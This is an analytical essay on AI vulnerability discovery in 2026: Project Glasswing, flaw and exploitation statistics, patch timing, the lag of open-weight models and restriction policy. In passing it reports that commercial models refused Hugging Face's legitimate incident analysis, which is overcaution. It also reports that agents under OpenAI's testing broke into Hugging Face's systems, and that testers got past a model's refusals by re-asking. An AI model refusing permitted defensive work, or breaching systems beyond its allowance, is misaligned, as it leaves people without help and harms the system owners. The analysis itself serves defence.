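In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that the model was better at finding flaws than other companies' models and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. The Firefox comparison shows a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, but it doesn't show how the new model compares with rivals. *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had comparable tools by July.

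Anthropic responded to the danger by giving selected defenders the model first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. In the first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them severe.

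In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

### From sparse to dense coverage

Before 2026, there were too few security experts to examine more than a small part of the world's software. Fuzzers didn't help much, because somebody has to prepare each part of a program for them, and they reach little of the code in many important programs.

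A model needs almost no preparation to search software for flaws, so defenders can search all of it. This moves both sides from sparse towards dense coverage. Under the zero-day formula, sparse coverage gives the attacker the advantage, and dense coverage gives it to the defender.

One analyst of the public evidence on Mythos Preview estimates that the model, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. On that estimate, no later model will find as many old flaws in the same code, because at most 30 per cent remain. The analyst reasons that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to see for anyone who reads the right file. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of two events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols are harder to see.

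The estimate is a best guess, and Mozilla's experience is a reason for caution. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, so many flaws had remained after the search with Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may have come from a more thorough search rather than a better model.

Searching the same code again with a different model would be a good test of what share of the flaws defenders have found. If they had already found three-quarters of the flaws, and all the flaws were equally hard to find, about three-quarters of those found in the second search would be repeats.

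In Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650, or 23 per cent of all entries, between September and November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise means that its searches have begun to overlap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead treats the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which does not fit that definition. The overlap is weak evidence about how many flaws remain, because similar models are likely to miss the same ones.

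Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, also expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

Developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite, which was fixed before it reached users. But AI assistants also produce large amounts of throwaway software for a single user or task. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) warns that flaws in such software never reach a public catalogue, though attackers can still use them.

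### A published fix reveals the flaw

When software already in use has a flaw, its maker has to publish a repair, and the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can read the changed lines in an open-source project, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a closed program. The usual practice is to keep the written details private for about 45 days after a repair, but this doesn't hide the repair itself.

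Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it without help, starting from a flaw's catalogue number and a reference to the change that fixed it. Carlini and colleagues describe two such exploits, one that took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and another that took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

A simple calculation, offered here as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose computers install a repair at random times, after U days on average, and an exploit exists x days after the repair appears. The average computer is then exposed to the exploit for

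U · e^(−x/U) days.

| Average time to install | Exposure if the exploit takes 14 days | Exposure if it takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.3 days | 4.5 days |
| 30 days | 18.8 days | 29.5 days |

The slow organisation is worse off in both cases, but faster exploits increase its exposure by only about half. The quick organisation's exposure rises fifteenfold, because it used to finish updating before most attackers were ready. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that slow companies will have to become even faster than today's best defenders.

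Carlini's team recommends automatic updates and patches that people can install without a restart. It also suggests that software makers stop holding most patches for a monthly release. If a flaw is found before the software ships, nobody has to install a patch, because nobody is running the faulty version yet.

The record of attacks suggests that publication matters more than secret discoveries. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found that 23 per cent of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication. For the rest, the first known attack came later. The share was 29 per cent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). These shares imply about 117 such flaws in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer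 than the 2025 average of 128 per half-year. Attackers' use of unpublished flaws had therefore not visibly grown by the summer, although some of these attacks go unnoticed.

### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

By mid-November 2026, more than twice as many new software flaws had been recorded as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which uses figures from VulnCheck. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Its count stood at 100,222 on 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

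Some of this growth comes from old flaws. Help Net Security notes that VulnCheck and the software-hosting site GitHub had been adding them to the catalogues. But in June the international association of security response teams still expected only about 66,000 flaws for the whole year.

VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4 per cent. Even if that share stays the same, defenders face more exploited flaws as the total grows. At 1.4 per cent, the 2025 total would mean about 670 exploited flaws and the November total about 1,400.

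The actual counts have risen more slowly than this. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, and Clubic reports 1,363 additions by mid-November 2026. That is already 54 per cent more than in all of 2025, and the average number of additions per month is about 76 per cent higher. Dividing these additions by the flaws recorded in the same year gives about 1.8 per cent for 2025 and 1.4 per cent for 2026, so by this measure the share has fallen. This ratio is rough, because a flaw added to the list in one year may have entered the catalogues years earlier. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1 per cent, by the end of that year.

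The yearly figures also don't show that VulnCheck's list grew faster later in 2026. It grew by nearly 500 flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month, close to the 2025 rate of 74. The remaining 860 or so were added in the next four and a half months, at about 190 a month. The US government's shorter list of exploited flaws followed a similar pattern. It showed no rise by late July, but in October Talos put it 37 per cent above the previous year, while published flaws were up 105 per cent.

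Commentators who dismissed the danger in July relied on figures that have since changed. Part of the jump may be due to better recording of exploitation, and the monthly rates come from irregularly updated lists. But since the summer, the number of exploited flaws seems to have grown about as fast as the number of recorded flaws.

Attackers are also moving faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Because of this delay, many flaws published this autumn have not yet had time to show up as exploited, so the exploited share for 2026 may still rise.

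Microsoft's monthly releases show both the surge and this delay. Talos counted about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. When the October release came out, Talos knew of attacks on only one of the flaws in it.

Flaws found with AI are no more dangerous than others on average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in total in a similar update a year earlier, and its own staff had found 401 of the 433. Much of the increase in recorded flaws therefore comes from defenders finding and fixing their own mistakes. The number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of danger, and it could fall later because few are left to find or because the people who process reports are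 overwhelmed.

### Reports that nobody has fixed

Google and Microsoft can assign staff to handle many reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) drew attention to this in November, using figures from VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. Of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, 217 were marked as fixed, another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, and 193 were still being prepared for reporting. Garrity called the record a staggering failure.

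The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger shows a higher repair rate. On 2 November, it listed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as repaired, or about 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the ledger. The ledger may show fewer repairs because it reveals most details of a flaw only when the flaw's private period ends. Garrity counted only 15 new repairs in the ledger between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629.

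Comparisons with Anthropic's 37,966 "findings" are also misleading, because that number includes every crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, whether or not anyone had checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. More than half of the reports had been added to the ledger since early September, so the usual 90 days for fixing those had not yet passed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also excludes flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products.

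Even 12 per cent is low, and it is close to the figure from May, when maintainers had repaired 75 of 530 severe flaws. Some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used Anthropic's public models on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to contact an outside maintainer, wait for a reply or agree on a publication date.

Reports that don't describe security flaws add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool used on a huge number of devices, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he has made public, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision. This is compatible with the 94 per cent confirmation rate, which includes mistakes that maintainers see no reason to fix.

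Claude and software maintainers also disagree about how severe flaws are. In April, experts hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but maintainers later gave much lower ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers know which parts of a program outsiders can reach, which may make their ratings more accurate, but they may also prefer not to advertise a severe flaw.

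A flaw that has been reported but not repaired is still a risk, because someone else may find it. Other developers had already found and repaired 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could also have found them first.

Stenberg ended curl's payments for vulnerability reports in January, after AI-generated reports overwhelmed the team. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a minor or moderate flaw in curl has had to report it publicly and immediately, and the team handles only serious flaws in private. This saves the team time, but attackers can read the public reports before a fix exists.

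Anthropic took a similar approach in October, when it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. Maintainers decide when the reports arrive, and they also take over sorting real flaws from false alarms.

### Organisations that update slowly

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into two groups. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, search their own code and repair flaws quickly. Trailing-edge ones run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone cite the low share of British businesses with a rule for prompt updates, as well as survey findings that only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

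Until now, such neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Many companies were easy to break into, but there were far fewer skilled attackers than weak targets, and attackers focused on the most profitable ones. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by the likely gain exceeds its cost. Suppose an attack on a dental practice has a 10 per cent chance of yielding $5,000, making it worth $500 on average. Nobody would spend $2,000 worth of an expert's time on it, but if an AI agent can carry it out for $50, the practice becomes a target, even though its security and the number of flaws in its software have not changed.

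On this account, the number of flaws matters less than how hard they are to exploit. Repairing most of the flaws in widely used software would not protect a company that still runs old versions or has weak passwords. Murphy and Stone expect many such companies to invest in security only after a damaging attack.

In 2025 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, the two sides came out nearly even. This supports the view that AI does not inherently favour attackers. But every system in such a contest has a defender who responds, so the result applies far better to leading-edge organisations than to a dental practice.

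Some equipment can't be updated. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a device that controls supermarket refrigeration. An attacker tried to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. Copeland, the company that sells the device, has issued no repairs for it since March, so a shop can only take it off the open internet and plan to replace it. French investigators found controllers from the same product family among the equipment damaged in a sabotage campaign against refrigeration in about 700 supermarkets. France blames the campaign on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but the attempts VulnCheck saw came from unrelated opportunists.

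Organisations with too many updates to install can still choose which to install first. In June, the US cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines and told organisations to begin with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines that anyone can reach from the internet. Since attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, this removes much of the danger with much less work. This approach becomes less effective as attackers exploit flaws sooner after publication, because a flaw may not be on any priority list until attacks have begun.

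### Giving defenders better access

Project Glasswing is one form of differential access, the practice of giving defenders a capability earlier than others or in a stronger version. OpenAI planned a similar restricted release in April through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The case for differential access is strongest when the first users are software makers, because one repair by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect everyone who installs it, even people who don't have the model or know how to use it.

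Restricting one model has limited effect on attackers, who can use others. Google has confirmed that criminals or spies used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

Early access also helps defenders only if it eases the bottleneck in their work. Before Glasswing, the bottleneck was finding flaws, but within weeks it had become checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic's initial commitments of up to $100 million in use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations reflected the earlier problem. In June, it said it would shift its support towards repairing flaws and getting the repairs installed. A maintainer with a thousand unread reports would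 probably benefit more from a paid assistant than from a model that is better at finding flaws.

About 200 organisations are a small part of those that need help. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. It can't simply release the models to everyone with their security abilities removed, because repairing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it. The requests are often the same too. A user who asks for proof that a flaw is real may be a maintainer deciding what to fix first or a thief who wants to exploit it.

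Anthropic now tries to distinguish defenders from attackers by checking who they are. Its general models block many security requests, but professionals who pass a check can have some of the blocks lifted. On 6 October, Anthropic divided this scheme into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of the levels. Such checks favour organisations with a security team that can apply. Trailing-edge organisations mostly have no such team, so they depend on suppliers to find the flaws and install the repairs automatically.

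## How long defenders have before a capability spreads

Anthropic can check who uses its most capable models and cut off anyone who misuses them. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The head start that defenders get from a closed model therefore ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model can do the same things.

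### The gap between closed and open-weight models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, covering only hacking and related skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

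The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. A data analyst with no security training could attempt the easiest, while the hardest usually require someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at every level of difficulty.

The upper figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One of them has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who respond to the attack.

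AISI warns against projecting the gap forward. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and AISI's result doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match them. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The study uses its own set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

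The gap is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and counted the days between each open-weight release and the release of the first closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

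These figures show no steady trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. They also depend heavily on the test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

These figures only approximate the defenders' head start. Raschka measures the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, but the gap then grows until the next one appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka also starts counting when a closed model becomes publicly available, although its developer had it earlier and may have shared it with selected defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

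Attackers may also need time to put a downloaded model to use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 AI chips. Attackers who can rent that many chips face little further delay. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

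### How falling costs spread a capability

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why a capability spreads even if nobody publishes a model. The reason is the access effect, applied to the cost of computing power. If i is the money an actor invests, the performance p of the resulting model is

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. The paper cites estimates that AI chips do twice as much per dollar every two years, and that the calculations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halve every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. In one example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and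 $5 in 2021, which is close to that rate.

The paper then describes three actors whose spending stays constant: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As efficiency improves, the investor becomes able to train a model with some "Capability X" first, then the company, then the individual.

The paper gives no dates for these steps. As an illustration, suppose Capability X costs $100 million when the large investor reaches it, and that the company can spend $1 million and the individual $10,000. If the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, the company reaches it after 3.6 years and the individual after 7.2.

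Costs have probably fallen faster in recent years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. With a factor of 16 and the same improvement in chips, the company would need 1.5 years and the individual about three. The estimate is very uncertain, and the post's forecast for the following year ranges from a factor of 2 to a factor of 200.

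Open-weight releases shorten the individual's wait much more. Once any well-funded developer publishes a model with Capability X, nobody else needs to train one. The gap of a few months is therefore how long the fastest such developer, at present usually a Chinese company, takes to catch up with the leading closed developers.

A company that follows the leaders can use much less computation than they do. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative, but Moonshot evidently used far less while trailing by under six months.

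### Distillation and the copying of skills

Part of the saving may come from distillation. The follower sends questions to a leading model, discards the answers it finds to be wrong and trains its own model on the rest. The leader may have paid experts for worked examples, or had its model attempt each problem hundreds of times to find a solution that works, but the follower gets a finished solution for the price of a query.

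A small number of examples can be enough to teach a model one skill. In *s1*, a paper from early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to generate worked solutions to 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on these 1,000 in less than half an hour, using 16 data-centre chips. The share of problems it solved in a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about a quarter to about half. Training on all 59,000 solutions did little better. *LIMO*, another 2025 paper, reported a similar effect with about 800 examples.

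Such results are possible because the model's earlier training already covered the mathematics. The examples mostly train it to work through a problem at length and check its steps. A thousand examples cannot teach a whole field that was missing from the earlier training, so matching a leading model on every subject takes far more. But a company that answers billions of questions is unlikely to notice a customer who collects a thousand good answers on one subject.

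Patel argues in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that copied data explains why followers catch up so fast. In his view, most recent progress comes from more and better training data, and anyone can extract such data from a model that answers the public's questions. The answers don't reveal the leader's training settings or design details. If these had driven most of the progress, he reasons, followers would be more than four months behind.

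His inference depends on training methods being hard to obtain. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have published less about their methods since 2023, but that methods still spread when staff change employers or others rediscover them. Moonshot also published a technical report with Kimi K3. The MIRI estimate cannot settle the question, because it would count gains from learning from another model's answers as an improvement in algorithms.

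If copying matters a lot, followers should take longer to acquire skills that leading companies restrict. The lag is indeed longer for hacking, where companies block many requests, than for general ability. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that no company has reason to restrict. The longer lag for hacking may therefore have nothing to do with blocked requests. A better test would be whether open-weight models take unusually long to match a model that its developer kept off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

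If Patel is right, leading companies have some control over how long the head start lasts. They could limit bulk queries, look for accounts that systematically collect answers, or wait longer before selling a model. None of these would stop a competitor from reaching the same capability through its own research.

### Defending with a better model

The performance effect lets large investors keep their lead. Pilz and colleagues see this as an opportunity for defence, because a leading developer could find a program's flaws before attackers with weaker models do. The lead may grow, since the largest companies have raised their spending on computing much faster than others and keep some improvements to themselves.

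The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the best possible program is now hardly better than an ordinary one. The ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice clone already convinces everyone who hears it. A better clone then doesn't help the fraudster, so followers need only reach the same level. The defender's better model may not help either, because a perfect clone leaves no traces for a detector to find.

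Even once capability reaches a ceiling, a company with more computing power can run more copies of its model. The extra copies are valuable when defenders have a lot to check, as in searching the world's software for flaws, but less so when one successful attack does most of the damage.

Some domains may favour the attacker even if the defender has a clearly better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein structure prediction model that may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In biology, large investors may not even reach a dangerous capability first. AlphaFold, a leading protein model of its time, took about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period.

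A better model also protects nobody until defenders deploy it. A tool that automatically stops intrusions needs access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. A tool that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Building the tool, getting permission and installing it all take up part of the head start.

### Whom a restriction delays

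Developers usually justify withholding a model by saying that it gives defenders time. Commey's paper divides the people affected into three groups to examine which of them a restriction delays. Skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get around a restriction by stealing or distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign model. Defenders such as small firms and volunteer maintainers may also want a substitute, but have fewer legal ways to get one. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were freely available but would not make the effort to find a substitute.

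In the model, members of each group find a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. A restriction gives skilled adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries' λ is higher.

Releasing the model openly helps only those who would not otherwise have found a substitute. After t years, Commey puts the capability that release has added to a group at

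q · e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The illustrative rates in the paper are 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table uses these rates, a rate of zero for opportunists and q = 1 for everyone. The result is then the share of each group that has the capability only because of the release.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share after one year | Share after three years |
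|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 12.6 months | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunists | no substitute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Releasing the model helps defenders more than skilled adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. After three years, nearly all skilled adversaries would have had a substitute without the release, while every opportunist who has the capability has it only because of the release. Whether the release does more good than harm then depends on how many opportunists there are, how much damage each can do, and how much protection defenders produce with the model.

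Releasing a model helps skilled adversaries more than defenders if the defenders would find substitutes faster, perhaps because companies readily grant them access. The same can happen if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, as it might be in biology.

An incident in July 2026 shows how a restriction can delay a defender. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and an emergency arrangement with the commercial providers might have solved the problem without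 an open-weight model.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt. Commey's model can represent both Delangue's expectation that an open model will give defenders a great deal of protection and Papadatos's expectation that they will be slow to use it.

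Commey also compares four policies: keeping a model closed, giving it to selected defenders before an open release, releasing it immediately with safeguards, and releasing it immediately with few safeguards. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still stop some opportunists. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 44 per cent, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, closed access in 18 per cent and immediate release with few safeguards in 7 per cent.

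These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, closed access was best in 32 per cent of combinations and release with safeguards in 33 per cent. The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled adversaries need to find a substitute and how much harm newly equipped opportunists would do. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a release decision depends on than for making the decision.

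### The chance of deploying a defence in time

A head start is only useful to defenders who finish their work before it ends. Suppose selected defenders get a model at time zero and finish installing their protection at a rate μ, so that the average rollout takes 1/μ years. Adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The probability that a defender finishes before both events is

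μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the probability that the defender finishes before the adversary finds a substitute, if there is no public release. The second is the probability that at least one of them succeeds before the release. The two can be multiplied because, with constant rates, who succeeds first does not depend on when the first success happens. Commey's paper derives this result as Proposition 5 by adding up the chances that the defender finishes at each moment while the adversary still lacks the capability.

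| Average rollout | λ = 0.95, release after 6 months | λ = 0.95, release after 12 months | λ = 2, release after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Six months | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Two years | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

A window of six months is close to the measured lag for hacking. A company that updates its customers' software automatically might be near the top row, and a hospital that has to replace old equipment might be near the bottom. For the hospital, doubling the window to a year raises the chance from 0.18 to 0.26. Halving the rollout time to a year instead raises it to 0.32.

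λ = 0.95 is one of Commey's illustrative assumptions, and it may be too low for hacking. The right-hand column uses λ = 2, which means skilled adversaries need six months on average. This lowers every figure, but rollout speed still makes the largest difference. Even if no adversary could find a substitute before the release, an organisation with an average rollout of two years would have only a 22 per cent chance of finishing within six months.

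A constant rate is also a rough description of how models spread. It implies that a few adversaries find a substitute in the first week while others wait for years. In practice, one open-weight release gives everyone a substitute on the same day, a common shock that Commey's model rules out. The formula also assumes that a defence is fully effective once it is in place, although a patch may be faulty and attackers may find another way in. It covers only defenders who receive the model early.

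### Restricting a capability or adapting to it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The essay replies to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of malicious hands by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that each measure may be useful but thinks none can hold back a given capability indefinitely.

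Toner's argument rests on the fall in cost that Pilz and colleagues describe. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few companies with the largest computing centres. But a model that helps a novice attack a power grid is still dangerous after more advanced models have overtaken it, and each year more people can train or run one. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

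Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, plan for recovery after a large attack, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, none of which requires AI. To lengthen the buffer, she supports having developers delay the open release of a new capability by months or years, and having researchers test models early for dangerous abilities so that preparation starts sooner. She concedes that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

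In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort measures by where they act in the chain of events that leads to harm from AI. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Restrictions on building or spreading a capability act at the start of the chain. Adaptation means reducing the damage while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

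Adaptation can work in three ways, all of which apply to cloned voices and faces. A prison sentence for publishing fake intimate images makes people less likely to publish them (avoidance). Calling back on a known number stops an attempted fraud (defence). A bank that reimburses the victim limits the damage after a fraud has succeeded (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, which they criticise for blocking good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses every question about viruses is less useful to medical students and vaccine developers. If hospitals and laboratories are better prepared, society can accept wider access to this knowledge.

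In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more of three features it has: it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing capable models would have at least the first two. They argue that enforcing such a ban would require a government to license models, control open-weight releases, and tighten these controls as training became cheaper.

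They also call restriction brittle because it depends on a single barrier. One discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could break that barrier and leave a society that relied on it unprepared. A large gain in data efficiency could be such a discovery if it also reduced the computation needed.

People who argue that defenders can benefit from a widely available capability cite fuzzers as their main precedent. These programs have long searched software for flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Another precedent is encryption, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s because criminals might use it, and which later became the basis of online banking.

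The fuzzer precedent is weaker for current models, which can both find a flaw and write a working exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They say governments have done little to prepare because preparing takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. This is also a problem for their own proposal, because a slow government may achieve little in the few months before a capability spreads.

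Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further, arguing that open-weight models have already made it pointless to debate restrictions on models like Mythos Preview. The tests of Kimi K3 a month later count against this, since the newest closed models were still well ahead. A six-month lead is long enough for a software maker to fix many flaws, though far too short for most of its customers to modernise their systems.

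Pilz and colleagues argue that preparation may not be enough when a capability gives attackers a strong, lasting advantage, or when the only effective defence is too intrusive. Governments may then have to limit the capability's spread. Since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will require this, Pilz and colleagues want governments to have the legal means ready in advance. Developers could give trusted researchers access to a model without publishing its weights, or agree to pause work on a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a pause would probably work only while few actors have the capability, and that the access effect would make it less effective over time.

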